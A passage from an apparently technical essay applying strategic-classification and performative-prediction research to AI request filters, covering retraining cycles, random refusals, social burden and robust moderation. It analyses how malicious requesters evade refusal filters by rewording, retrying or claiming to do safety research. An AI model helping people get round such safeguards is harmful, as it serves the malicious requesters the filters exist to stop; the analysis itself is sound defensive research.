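These are all worst-case results. It is still unknown whether stable models are hard to find in Hardt's original game, where Jury can't influence the manipulation cost. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect they may be easier to find there.

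### A filter that comes and goes

The earlier example of 1,000 requests shows what retraining can do to a request-intent classifier. Attack vocabulary appears in 95 of the 950 honest requests and 45 of the 50 malicious ones. Serving a malicious request incurs a loss of 10, and refusing an honest one incurs a loss of 1. Suppose the company receives these requests every month and retrains at the end of each month, and that requesters adapt immediately to the current rule.

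In a month without a filter, refusing the 140 requests with attack vocabulary would have caused a loss of 95 and prevented a loss of 450, so the company turns the filter on. The 45 malicious requesters then reword their requests. In the new data, only honest requesters use attack vocabulary, so the filter seems to do only harm, and the company drops it. If rewording is even slightly inconvenient, the 45 go back to their usual words, and the cycle starts again.

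Neither rule is stable, because retraining on the data from either one leads to the other. The loss is 500 in months without the filter and 595 in months with it, for an average of 548. The company would do better to stop retraining and leave the filter off.

The company could also refuse a random share of the requests that contain attack vocabulary. Suppose the effort of rewording offsets 5% of what the answer is worth to each malicious requester, and he can't resend the same message. He will keep his usual words as long as the refusal rate is no higher than 5%. At 5%, the company's loss is about 482, the lowest it can reach with this filter. But this policy isn't stable either. The data would still contain all 45 malicious requests with attack vocabulary, and a company that retrained on them would refuse every request containing that vocabulary.

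When the refusal rate rises just above 5%, all 45 reword at once. Even a tiny increase past 5% shifts the data by the same large amount, so no finite ε bounds the sensitivity of this distribution map, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

### Sharp boundaries and imperfect gaming

The example exaggerates how abruptly requesters respond by giving all 45 the same cost, but yes-or-no decisions tend to produce abrupt responses even when costs differ. A subject who gains nothing from getting closer to the boundary without reaching it will either move to the boundary or stay where he is. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, prove that fully informed subjects who respond this way pile up at the boundary and leave a gap just below it.

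They also show that no rule is stable if some randomly chosen subjects don't game at all. Suppose a school admits children with at least 140 books at home, and that children with more books are more likely to be good students. Many families have bought just enough books to reach 140. If most of the children with exactly 140 are weak students, the school would do better on these data with a threshold of 141. If at least half are good students, then children who started with 139 books are probably better on average than this group, and some of them still have 139 because their families didn't buy any. The school would then do better with a threshold of 139. Retraining moves the threshold in both cases, so 140 isn't stable.

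Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt that people usually respond so precisely. Lenders commonly used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff, but scores in a 2003 dataset did not pile up there. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each subject responds to a slightly wrong version of the classifier. The data then change smoothly, and stable rules exist again.

But scores on New York's high school exit exams did pile up at the cutoffs while teachers could adjust their own students' marks. The teachers knew the rule and fully controlled the score. A malicious requester who can rewrite a message with a second language model, and retry until it works, is in much the same position. A casual requester is more like a loan applicant. Even if casual requesters smooth out the response, it may still be far too steep for retraining to converge. If most of the 45 start rewording at refusal rates between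 4% and 6%, ε is finite but very large.

Developers can always bring ρ below 1 by adding a penalty for large parameters, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful equilibria. With a heavy enough penalty, retraining would converge only because the classifier gave nearly every request the same score.

### Conditions on predictions

Perdomo and colleagues require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, which rules out neural networks and therefore most request classifiers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this requirement by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. This assumption is also more realistic, since few requesters know a classifier's parameters.

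One of their examples resembles a user rewording a refused request. A social media platform rejects a post, and the user changes some of the wording and resubmits it. In their model, the user replaces the features that are easy to change with those of a randomly chosen post. They prove that retraining converges in this model if every post, however innocent, has more than a 50% chance of rejection, a rate at which no company could run an AI model. Their result for neural networks requires about 67% and guarantees only that the classifier ends up near a stable one.

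Their measure of how far the data shift is also stricter. It becomes infinite if one model's data include something that never appears in another's, as when malicious requests with attack vocabulary disappear altogether. They show that retraining can alternate between models forever if the earth mover's distance is used instead.

Similar predictions do not always lead to similar data. With a cutoff of 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same prediction but lead to opposite decisions, and requesters respond to the decision. Mofakhami and colleagues leave responses to decisions for future work.

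### Slow adaptation

The basic theory assumes that the data finish adapting to each model before the company deploys the next one. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this adaptation might take hours for drivers who follow a navigation app and years for loan applicants. In a version of the theory with slow adaptation, the data depend on both the current model and the earlier data.

Slow adaptation makes the filter much more useful. Suppose that each month only a tenth of the malicious requesters who would benefit from changing their wording do so. The filter then reduces the average loss to about 357 for 15 months. After that, the company alternates between two months without the filter and six months with it, and the average loss is about 480. Retraining still doesn't converge, but the swings are smaller and the company does better than with no filter.

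These gains come entirely from the delay. They are smaller if requesters share what works, since the whole group can then adapt almost as fast as its quickest member.

### Keeping old data

A company can also retrain on older data along with the latest. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two rounds of data raises the convergence threshold from 1 to about 1.155, in a setting similar to that of Mofakhami and colleagues.

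In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) have the company retrain each time on all the data so far, then choose at random among all the models it has trained. If the loss is strongly convex, this mixture becomes stable however the data respond, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The PPAD result doesn't apply here because it covers only finding a single stable model. In the example of the self-defeating forecast, retraining on all past data gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, which approach one half.

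However, the event never settles, because it happens whenever the forecast is slightly below one half and doesn't happen whenever the forecast is exactly one half. The filter has the same problem. Suppose the company uses all its past data to estimate what share of requests with attack vocabulary are malicious, and refuses such requests when the share is above the break-even point of 1 in 11. The estimate settles close to 1 in 11, but the filter keeps switching between refusing these requests and allowing them.

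| Data used for retraining | Share of months with the filter on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (filter always off) | 0% | 500 |
| Last month | 50% | 548 |
| Last two months | 67% | 563 |
| All past months | 79% | 575 |
| None (filter always on) | 100% | 595 |

With immediate adaptation, a longer memory makes things worse. The old data include malicious requests with attack vocabulary from months when the filter was off, so the company keeps choosing a filter that no longer catches anyone. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because Khorsandi and colleagues assume that the data respond smoothly, and Farina and Perdomo's guarantee covers the training loss, which here is the error of the estimate and not the harm from the decisions.

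The company could apply their method directly to the harm by adjusting the random refusal rate in small steps after each round. The rate would then stay close to 5%, slightly above it about 79% of the time. This produces a stable mixture with an average loss of 500, no better than having no filter, whereas holding the rate at 5% gives 482. Random refusals also do little against someone who can send the same request again. At a rate of 5%, someone who sends a request twice has only a 1 in 400 chance of being refused both times.

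Finding a stable mixture may also require many deployments. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that reduces the number to roughly d·log(1/δ) for a model with d parameters and an accuracy of δ. They prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. Ignoring constant factors, this is about 23 deployments for 5 parameters and an accuracy of 0.01, but about 7,000 for 1,000 parameters and an accuracy of 0.001. They observe that a large platform may make only a few dozen deployments a year, so the method might suit a company that adjusts a few thresholds, but not one that retrains a whole language model. They also show that if ρ is at most 1, the company can average the models in the mixture they construct into a single stable model.

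### Who moves first

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the side that updates more slowly leads the game. If a spam filter stays the same for months, the email provider leads and spammers respond to the filter. If the provider retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers lead, and a sensible spammer chooses emails with the filter's reaction in mind.

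Both sides can be better off when the subjects lead. In one example, a regression model predicts an outcome from features that subjects can shift by up to a fixed amount. When the company leads, subjects shift their features as far as they can, and the company has to give those features little weight. When subjects lead, they hold back, because they know that a larger shift would make the company give the features less weight. The company predicts more accurately, and the subjects still get higher predictions.

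This depends on subjects acting as a group. In the filter example, 36 of the 45 malicious requesters could agree to reword permanently. Requests with attack vocabulary would then be malicious so rarely that a company that retrains quickly would leave the filter off, and all 50 would get answers. But each of the 36 would be tempted to go back to his usual words and leave the rewording to the others. People with no loyalty to one another probably can't keep up such an agreement.

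Requesters usually adapt faster than the company. They can try a new wording within seconds, while a company needs time to collect data, train a classifier and test it. By this argument the company is the leader, but it benefits only if it accounts for how people will respond to its classifier. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, a slow company tries small variations of its classifier, waits for people to respond, and moves in whichever direction reduces its loss after the response. A company that did this with the refusal rate would find that raising it helps up to 5% and hurts beyond that. An equally slow company that simply retrains on last month's data ends up in the cycle.

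### Labels that no longer fit

All of this assumes that the company knows which requests were malicious. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that correct labels are easy to get in a simulation but not after a real deployment.

If annotators, who see only the text, label the 45 reworded requests as harmless, training on those labels may make the next classifier more lenient towards the phrases that malicious requesters have just adopted.

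The company may not be able to tell whether its filter works. Suppose the 45 malicious requesters give up instead of rewording. The filter then works well, with a loss of 145 instead of 500, but the data look almost the same as if all 45 had reworded. Attack vocabulary appears only in honest requests in both cases, and the only visible difference is that the company receives 955 requests instead of 1,000, which could easily be ordinary variation. A company that retrains on these data will drop the filter in both cases, and if the 45 had given up, they can then return and get their answers.

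## Decision rules designed to withstand manipulation

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a company can do better by deliberately underusing its latest data than by repeatedly retraining to make full use of them. People then gain less from manipulating the data, so the data become more reliable.

### Relying less on data that people can change

One of their examples is a search engine that ranks websites. Let η be a site's true relevance and x the relevance that its text appears to have. The search company gives each site the score

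Y = βx + β₀

where β is the weight on the data. A site's owner wants a high score and can inflate x, at a cost of (x − η)²/(2mγ). Here m describes how easy the data are to manipulate in general, and γ describes how good this particular owner is at it. Adding one more unit to x raises the score by β and costs (x − η)/(mγ), so the owner stops when the two are equal:

x = η + mβγ

Owners therefore manipulate more when the company puts more weight on the data. This does harm only because γ differs between owners. If it were the same for everyone, the company could subtract the same amount from every site. Suppose m is 1 and two sites both have a relevance of 5, but one owner has a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 3. With a weight of 1, the sites appear to have relevances of 6 and 8. With a weight of 0.5, they appear to have relevances of 5.5 and 6.5, which halves the false difference between them.

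The company wants Y to be close to η, and its loss is the average of (Y − η)². Before it uses the data, x equals η, so an ordinary regression gives a weight of 1. Once it adopts that weight, owners respond and a new regression gives a lower one. In Frankel and Kartik's main numerical example, η and γ vary equally and independently, and m is 1. Repeated retraining then gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, which converge to a performatively stable weight of about 0.7. The best weight to commit to is about 0.6. A fresh regression at that weight would give about 0.75, so the company has to keep a lower weight than the one that best fits its data.

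| Rule | Weight on the data | Weight a fresh regression suggests | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Naive rule | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fixed point of retraining | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best rule to commit to | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

(The losses assume that the company chooses β₀ to cancel out the average amount of manipulation.)

Frankel and Kartik explain why the lower weight gives a smaller total loss by dividing the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that remains even if the company interprets x as well as a linear rule can. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a different weight than the regression suggests. At the fixed point, misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in the weight adds almost nothing to it. Information loss, however, falls as soon as the weight is lowered. Lowering the weight from 0.68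 to 0.59 reduces information loss by about 0.06 and adds about 0.03 of misallocation loss.

The gain in this example is modest. If η and γ are uncorrelated, the best weight is always at least about 79% of the stable one. But commitment can help far more when the people with the lowest η are also the best at manipulation, as when sellers of poor products buy fake reviews. In an extreme case, the fixed point is barely better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is nearly perfect. Malicious requesters may resemble those sellers, although the extreme case also requires a particular level of manipulability.

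Commitment is harder when companies compete. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit scores puts itself at a disadvantage, because borrowers manipulate their scores for all banks at once. An AI company would have the same problem if malicious requesters worded their prompts the same way for every model, because its own leniency would then do little to discourage rewording.

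### Refusing only some requests

In the example of 1,000 requests, the refusal rate for attack vocabulary corresponds to β. The earlier calculation assumed that the effort of rewording offsets 5% of the answer's value to a malicious requester. If it offsets 20% instead, the company can refuse just under 20% of requests with attack vocabulary, chosen at random, without making rewording worthwhile for anyone. It would then refuse about 9 of the 45 malicious requests that contain attack vocabulary and about 19 of the 95 honest ones.

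| Refusal rate for attack vocabulary | Malicious requests served | Honest requests refused | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 0 | 500 |
| Just under 20% | 41 | 19 | 429 |
| Just over 20% | 50 | 19 | 519 |
| 100% | 50 | 95 | 595 |

A refusal rate of 15% still gives a loss of 447, so the company should err on the low side if it is unsure how much trouble rewording is.

The gain is smaller if requesters differ. Suppose that rewording offsets between 0 and 40% of the answer's value, depending on the requester, and that the 45 malicious requesters are spread evenly over that range. Each increase in the refusal rate makes a few more of them reword. The best rate is about 16%, with a loss of 472. The only stable rate is about 32%. At that rate, so many have reworded that refusing attack vocabulary does as much harm as good, and the loss is 500, the same as with no filter. As in Frankel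 and Kartik's model, the best rule is milder than the stable one.

Like the full filter, partial refusal doesn't suit the most dangerous requests. If the loss from serving a malicious request is 100 instead of 10, partial refusal has a loss of about 4,119, compared with 950 for refusing everything.

Research is more encouraging about random rules than about secret ones. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study rules that use a single feature, and score each rule by its accuracy minus what deserving subjects spend on gaming. Under fairly general assumptions about the cost of gaming, the best random rule by this measure gives nobody a reason to game it. For example, if families would buy up to 40 books to win a school place, the school could raise the chance of admission by 2.5 percentage points per book, from zero at 80 books to certainty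 at 120. Nobody would then buy any. But once the counts are honest, a fixed threshold of 100 sorts the children better, so the school would be tempted to break its promise to use the random rule. Braverman and Garg suggest that it may be easier to collect less precise data than to promise not to use precise data fully. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, note that the best published random rule can't be worse than the best fixed one, since a fixed rule is a special case of a random one. They found that choosing at random between two decision trees could be more accurate than using the best single tree, but only when gaming was neither very easy nor very hard. The largest gain on each of three datasets was between 8 and 15 percentage points. Keeping a single tree secret sometimes worked even better at first, but on card fraud data this advantage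 disappeared once subjects had pooled about 100 decisions. Geary and Gouk also cite Ghalme and colleagues (2021), who showed that secrecy can considerably reduce the institution's own accuracy.

### Free retries

Geary and Gouk's rule makes a new random choice for every prediction, so, like all random refusals, it is weaker when people can resend the same message. If each malicious requester can retry once without penalty, a 20% refusal rate leaves only about 2 of the 45 without an answer instead of 9. If honest requesters don't retry, the company still turns away 19 of them, and its loss is 501, slightly worse than having no filter. With unlimited retries, the loss rises to 519.

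A higher refusal rate wouldn't solve this, because a malicious requester could try his usual words first and reword only after a refusal. The company could instead make one random choice per account and stick to it, but some people would open new accounts.

A consistently less detailed answer avoids the problem. Suppose the company answers every request that contains attack vocabulary but leaves out a fifth of the detail, and that harm and benefit are both proportional to detail. The 45 malicious requesters then do 8 units of harm each instead of 10, and the 95 honest ones lose a fifth of their benefit. The total loss is again 429: 360 from the 45, 50 from the 5 malicious requesters who never used attack vocabulary, and 19 from the honest requesters. Rewording a request would restore the missing detail but would take as much effort as that detail is worth, and resending the same message would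 bring the same answer.

The company has to leave out the same details every time, or people could piece together a full answer from several partial ones. Giving a less detailed answer also lets the company treat identical requests identically, which matters where the law or fairness rules out random decisions.

But harm may not be proportional to detail. If most of the harm comes from the first few sentences, leaving out a fifth of the detail achieves little. If a malicious requester needs every step, an incomplete answer is useless to him, and he will reword his request to get the rest. Whenever a requester can get the full answer by rewording, the company can reduce the answer's value to him by no more than the effort of rewording.

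### Stricter thresholds and who pays for them

Hardt's Jury, by contrast, lets people game the rule but raises the threshold to allow for it. Her threshold is 140 books, so good students who start with fewer must buy more to get in.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. For a rule f, it is

B₊(f) = the average, over subjects who deserve acceptance, of the lowest c(x, x′) for which f(x′) = 1

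where c(x, x′) is the cost of moving from the original features x to the accepted features x′. The formula also counts people who would give up rather than pay.

Suppose the better students are evenly spread between 100 and 200 books. A threshold of 100 imposes no burden on them, but it also admits weaker students who started with as few as 60. At a threshold of 120, the average burden is 2 books per better student, and weaker students who started with as few as 80 still get in. At 140, no weaker students get in, but the average burden is 8 books. Doubling the increase in the threshold from 20 to 40 books quadruples the burden, because more families have to buy books and they have to buy more on average.

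Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable if looking more deserving always takes more effort and looking less deserving takes none. Under that assumption, every rule has the same effect as some threshold on the probability that a subject deserves acceptance. Lowering the threshold from the level that would be best if nobody adapted would let in even more undeserving people, so the institution can improve its accuracy only by raising it. Raising it never makes acceptance easier for anyone, and every gain in accuracy comes with a higher social burden. The Stackelberg equilibrium has the highest accuracy and the highest burden of all the thresholds worth considering.

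They recommend choosing something in between when the burden matters. An agency distributing disaster aid can't afford to give much of it to people who don't need it, but those who do need it may be the least able to meet demanding conditions. Milli and colleagues also find an advantage in Nash equilibria, which correspond to stable models. In their version of the game, these equilibria form a range of thresholds with the Stackelberg threshold at the top, so the other equilibria impose a lower burden.

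The burden is also unequal when the groups face different costs. If every change costs one group κ times as much as another, and the groups are otherwise identical, the difference between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden on the low-cost group, so raising the threshold tends to widen the gap. Unequal starting points have a similar effect. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Milli and colleagues assumed that each extra point cost both groups the same and found that a higher threshold still widened the gap in burden.

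Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the high-cost group can leave both groups worse off. In the earlier example, rich families would buy up to 40 books and poor families up to 10, and a school whose priority is not to reject good students sets its threshold at 110. If the school subsidises books for poor families so that they will buy up to 35, it can raise the threshold to 135 without rejecting any good student, and it admits fewer weak students from rich families. But a poor family that started with 110 books used to pay nothing and now has to buy 25. A poor family that started with 100 still has to spend as much as the place is worth. Some rich children lose their places, and many other rich families have to buy more books.

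When an AI model applies a stricter threshold, honest requesters have to explain more, choose their words more carefully or prove who they are. Suppose that the company refuses all attack vocabulary and that rewording reduces the answer's value by a fifth for honest requesters too. The social burden then averages only 2% of an answer's value per honest requester, but it falls entirely on the tenth of them who used attack vocabulary. It is probably heaviest for people who write in a second language or don't know what caused the refusal. Published advice on how to phrase legitimate questions would work somewhat like a subsidy. It would help honest requesters at first, but malicious ones can read it too, and the company might then demand more from everyone.

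### Withholding the information itself

Partial refusals and strict thresholds both leave the full answer available to anyone willing to go to enough trouble. Kominers and Shapiro (2026), in *Robust Content Moderation*, ask what a moderator can achieve regardless of how people respond. In their model, a sender sends a message about something the receiver doesn't know, such as how to build a bomb. The moderator can block, change or label the message, and the receiver then decides what to do. A moderation policy is "robustly effective" if it changes the outcome in a way the receiver can't undo by responding differently to the messages that arrive.

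Kominers and Shapiro show that a moderation policy can be robustly effective only if it removes information, meaning that no procedure can reconstruct the unmoderated messages from the moderated ones. If such a procedure existed, the receiver could apply it to whatever arrived and then act exactly as he would have without moderation. The result follows from the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every purpose.

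A warning label fails this test because the receiver can ignore it. Even blocking can fail if the platform blocks only one particular set of instructions, because a receiver who knows the policy can work out what was in the blocked message.

Kominers and Shapiro compare this result with the history of large social media platforms. Most platforms have banned posting other people's personal information since launch or soon after, and such bans remove information. Fact-checking labels, which don't remove information, came later, and X and Meta have since ended or greatly reduced their use of outside fact-checkers. Kominers and Shapiro suggest that the labels' lack of robustness is one reason, though fact-checking is also expensive and hard to scale.

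The condition is stricter when the sender can adapt or the receiver can choose among several senders. The moderator then has to remove the information from every available message that could carry it. Requests to an AI model fit this version well, since a requester can ask for the same help in many ways and each may bring a different response. Suppose a company gives full instructions to people who say they are doing safety research and refuses everyone else. Anyone can make that claim, so anyone can still get the instructions. The policy therefore isn't robustly effective, even if stated purposes predicted real ones well in the past. A limit on content can be robustly effective if it withholds the same help whatever purpose the requester gives.

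Hardt's spam example also favored content, but it depended on a specific manipulation cost. Kominers and Shapiro's standard requires no cost function or estimate of how many requesters are malicious, but it ignores how difficult it is for requesters to respond to the rule. Refusing just under 20% of attack vocabulary isn't robustly effective, yet it reduces the loss from 500 to 429 as long as rewording takes effort and retries aren't free. A company that expects rewording to become effortless has more reason to adopt the stricter standard.

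Removing information can also prevent good outcomes. In one version of the bomb example, the same instructions can be used to make a harmless fertilizer, so a moderator who removes them to prevent the bomb also prevents the fertilizer. Kominers and Shapiro prove that a moderator can rule out the worst outcomes and keep the better ones only if people can reach the better ones without the removed information.

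In the example of 1,000 requests, if harm and benefit are both proportional to detail, leaving out part of the answer for everyone increases the total loss, because honest requesters lose more benefit than the harm it prevents. Leaving out half raises the loss from 500 to 725. But if one part of the answer accounts for 90% of the harm and only 10% of the benefit, leaving out that part for everyone reduces the loss to 145, of which 50 comes from the malicious requesters and 95 from the honest ones. This is as good as the filter on attack vocabulary was before anyone adapted to it, and rewording a request can't undo it. Whether an answer has such a part depends on the subject. For example, a general explanation may be enough for most students, while someone planning an attack needs exact quantities.

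Kominers and Shapiro think that moderating an AI model is harder than moderating a person in one way, because a model can express the same information in a great many forms and a thorough policy has to cover all of them. They think it is easier in another way, because the developer controls what the model learns and could in principle leave dangerous information out of its training data. The model then couldn't reveal that information under any wording, though it couldn't help an honest specialist either. In practice, removing the information can be difficult and can make the model worse at other things.

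A company also can't control what people learn elsewhere. In an earlier version of the paper, by Kominers and Shapiro (2024), a receiver finds the same instructions on another platform, where the moderator can't block them. A limit on content is therefore most valuable when people can't easily get the same help from another model, a website or a library.

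## What can be learned when requesters' costs and aims are unknown

Kominers and Shapiro's standard doesn't require an estimate of how hard manipulation is, but most of the other rules do. The right threshold for school admissions depends on how many books families would buy, and the best refusal rate for attack vocabulary depends on how hard it is to reword a request. An AI company can't look that up, but it might still find a good rule by trying several and comparing the results.

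Researchers study this as a repeated game. In each round, the company publishes a rule and a requester responds to it. The company then finds out whether its decision was right and may revise the rule.

### Two kinds of regret

Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, measure success in this game by Stackelberg regret. This is the company's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule, on the assumption that everyone would have responded to that rule instead. If f_t is the rule in round t, and r_t(f) is what requester t sends when rule f is in force, then

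Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ(f_t, r_t(f_t)) − min over f of Σ ℓ(f, r_t(f))

where ℓ is the loss. Ordinary regret, which most online learning methods minimize, uses r_t(f_t) in both sums. It scores every alternative rule on the messages that actually arrived.

For the filter on attack vocabulary, Stackelberg regret and ordinary regret favor opposite policies. Monthly retraining switched the filter on and off, with an average loss of 548 a month. The loss with no filter is 500, so the Stackelberg regret is 48 a month. Ordinary regret compares the company with a filter that is always on, because that filter's average loss on the same data is only 370 (145 for months without a filter and 595 for the rest). But a company that always kept the filter on would lose 595 every month.

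*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2020) proves that the two goals can be incompatible. In its example, classifier A is wrong 20% of the time after subjects adapt to it, and classifier B is wrong 25% of the time after they adapt to B, so the company should use A. On the data that A produces, however, B would be wrong only 5% of the time, so the ordinary regret of using A grows by 0.15 per round. On the data that B produces, A would be wrong 90% of the time. B is therefore performatively stable, and a company that minimizes ordinary regret can settle on B without ever noticing that A is better.

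### Learning without knowing the costs

Dong and colleagues let every subject have a different cost function, which the company never observes. It doesn't observe their original features either. They show that the company can still bring its average Stackelberg regret towards zero with a linear classifier if the cost depends only on the change a subject makes and meets three conditions:

- Every change has some cost.
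- The cost is convex, so a change halfway between two others costs no more than their average.
- Doubling a change more than doubles its cost, as with squared distance.

Under these conditions, the company's loss after subjects have responded is a convex function of the classifier's weights. The company can improve the classifier by adding a small random change to the weights in each round and moving the weights towards the changes that coincide with lower losses. With n rounds and d features, the regret is at most proportional to √d·n^(3/4). Halving the average regret per round therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds.

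Rewording can violate the first condition. If subjects can freely change a feature to which the classifier gives any weight, they have no finite best response in this model, because they can always raise their score by changing the feature further. Subjects in the model also benefit from every increase in their score. This fits a system that gives more detailed answers to safer-looking requests better than it fits one that either answers or refuses. In the model, only undeserving subjects adapt, but in practice honest requesters do too.

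Chen and colleagues study a company that makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing what its subjects want. The company knows the greatest distance δ that anyone will move, which is enough to work out how well many other rules would have performed. Suppose a school knows that no family will buy more than 40 books. It sees a child with 150 and later learns that he is a weak student. Any admission threshold up to 150 books would have admitted him and any threshold above 190 would have kept him out, so the school is unsure only about the thresholds in between.

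Their algorithm uses this reasoning to divide the possible classifiers into ever smaller regions. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the smallest region, and they prove that no method can do much better. But the algorithm has to compute volumes in many dimensions, which is extremely hard, so they present it as a result about information, not a practical method. It is also unclear what δ would be for text, because replacing one word can take a second or a minute and can move a message a short or a long way in a classifier's internal representation.

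Learning is much easier when the costs are known. *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the cost of changing features is known and proportional to the distance moved, and that there is a clear gap between the two kinds of subject. Under some further conditions, its main algorithm makes only finitely many mistakes, and subjects manipulate their features only finitely many times.

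### Counting the ways to change a message

Distance is awkward to define for text, and a manipulation graph doesn't need it. Each point in the graph is a possible input, with an edge to every input that a subject could turn it into. If the rule rejects a subject's input, the subject moves along one edge to an accepted input when one is available. Let k be the largest number of alternatives that any subject can reach.

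In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) ask how many mistakes a company makes before it finds a perfect rule among |H| candidates. If nobody games the rule, the company can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and discard those that were wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so a company that starts with a million makes at most 19 mistakes.

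This method can fail completely when people change their messages in response to the rule. Suppose honest requesters start with a plain question and can add any one of k reasons, and each candidate rule accepts only messages with a different one of those reasons. Since only one candidate accepts any given reason, the majority rejects every message. An honest requester is refused, but any candidate would have accepted him if used alone, because he would have added the reason it accepts. The mistake therefore doesn't rule out any candidate, and the company can repeat it forever.

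Ahmadi and colleagues fix this by accepting a message if at least 1/(k + 2) of the remaining candidates accept it. After a wrong acceptance, the company discards all the candidates that accepted the message. After a wrong refusal, it knows that the requester could find nothing acceptable among the k + 1 messages available to him, including his own. Fewer than 1/(k + 2) of the candidates accepted each of those messages, so more than 1/(k + 2) accepted none of them, and the company discards these. Every mistake removes at least 1/(k + 2) of the candidates, and the total is at most

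(k + 2) · ln |H|

With a million candidates and 10 alternatives, that is about 166 mistakes.

They also prove that no deterministic method can guarantee fewer than k − 1 mistakes. In the example with k reasons, whatever rule the company publishes will misjudge some requester, and that mistake will eliminate at most one candidate. The example is artificial, since a malicious requester can drop his reason but can't swap it for another. Still, it shows that no deterministic algorithm can avoid the dependence on k.

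### Too many paraphrases

A sentence with ten words that each have three interchangeable versions can be written in 59,049 ways. With a million candidate rules, the upper bound is then about 816,000 mistakes. A company that receives 1,000 requests a month could misjudge every one for 68 years without exceeding that bound. Even the lower bound corresponds to almost five years of constant error in the worst case.

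If an eleventh word also has three versions, the upper bound rises to about 2.4 million. The company could then get a better guarantee by accepting any message that at least one remaining candidate accepts. This rule never refuses an honest requester who can reach an acceptable message. Each wrong acceptance eliminates at least one candidate, so the company makes fewer than a million mistakes.

Grouping paraphrases by meaning seems a natural solution. If everyone can turn any paraphrase into any other, a rule that accepts one in effect accepts them all, so the company loses nothing by treating the group as a single point. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a related result for dense graphs. In the extreme case where every message can become every other, one mistake is enough to find a perfect rule, because such a rule could only accept everything or refuse everything. After grouping, k is only the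 number of other meanings a requester might switch to, such as narrower versions of his question, and could be 10 instead of 59,048.

The company needn't know exactly which changes are possible. A similar guarantee holds if its graph contains all the real edges plus some false ones, although k then counts the false ones too. If the company is unsure whether people can turn one message into another, it should assume they can.

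But grouping puts honest and malicious requesters who want the same help at the same point, so no rule can judge them all correctly. For that case, Ahmadi and colleagues give an upper bound on mistakes of e(k + 2)(ln |H| + OPT), where e is about 2.72 and OPT is the number of mistakes the best candidate makes. In the example of 1,000 requests, 50 are malicious, so the best rule that ignores wording is wrong 5% of the time. If k, the number of alternative meanings, is 10, the bound is larger than the total number of requests. It is informative only if k is 5 or less. Grouping therefore restores a meaningful bound when content largely determines who should get an answer, but not when the company is trying to tell apart people who ask for the same thing.

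The company can remove k from the bound by drawing a rule at random, but only if it shows the requester that rule before he responds. If he responds to the probabilities instead, the bound still depends on k. The best methods that Ahmadi and colleagues give also accept everyone in some randomly chosen rounds. Nobody has a reason to change his message in those rounds, so the company sees the originals. With a million requests and a million candidates, one version accepts everyone about 24,000 times. That may be tolerable for a spam filter, but if the requests are for dangerous help and 5% of requesters are malicious, the company would answer about 1,200 malicious requests in full, and more if people wait for such a round.

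### When the possible changes are unknown

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification*, show that the number of mistakes depends as much on what the company sees, and when, as on the number of alternatives, k. If the company knows the graph and sees each subject's original input before choosing a rule, mistakes grow only with the logarithm of k, a factor of about 16 (using base 2) for 59,048 alternatives. If it sees the input only afterwards, mistakes grow roughly in proportion to k for any deterministic method.

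They then suppose that the company doesn't know the graph but has a finite list of possible graphs that includes the right one. If the company sees the original first and the changed version afterwards, not knowing the graph adds only a term proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, so making the list a thousand times longer always increases the term by the same amount.

The guarantee no longer holds if the company sees both versions only after it has published its rule. Cohen and colleagues construct cases with n candidate rules and n possible graphs in which every deterministic method makes at least n − 1 mistakes, even though nobody has more than two alternatives. The company could do equally well without any graph by accepting whatever at least one remaining candidate accepts and eliminating candidates one at a time.

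An AI company occasionally sees both versions of a message, when someone is refused and sends a new version. From each such pair, the company learns one edge of the graph. The requesters who supply these pairs are probably the less careful ones, since a person who expects a refusal can finish rewriting before sending anything.

### Requesters who return

All these results assume that each requester cares only about his current request. A requester who plans to come back may do better by misleading the company now. For example, a regular customer might turn down a fair price so that the seller thinks he values the product less than he does.

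Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the company should wait before it uses what it has learned. They assume that a returning subject values each later round at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. If nothing he does affects the rule for D rounds, misleading the company can gain him at most γ^D/(1 − γ), when the most he can gain in a single round is 1. To keep this below ε, a delay of

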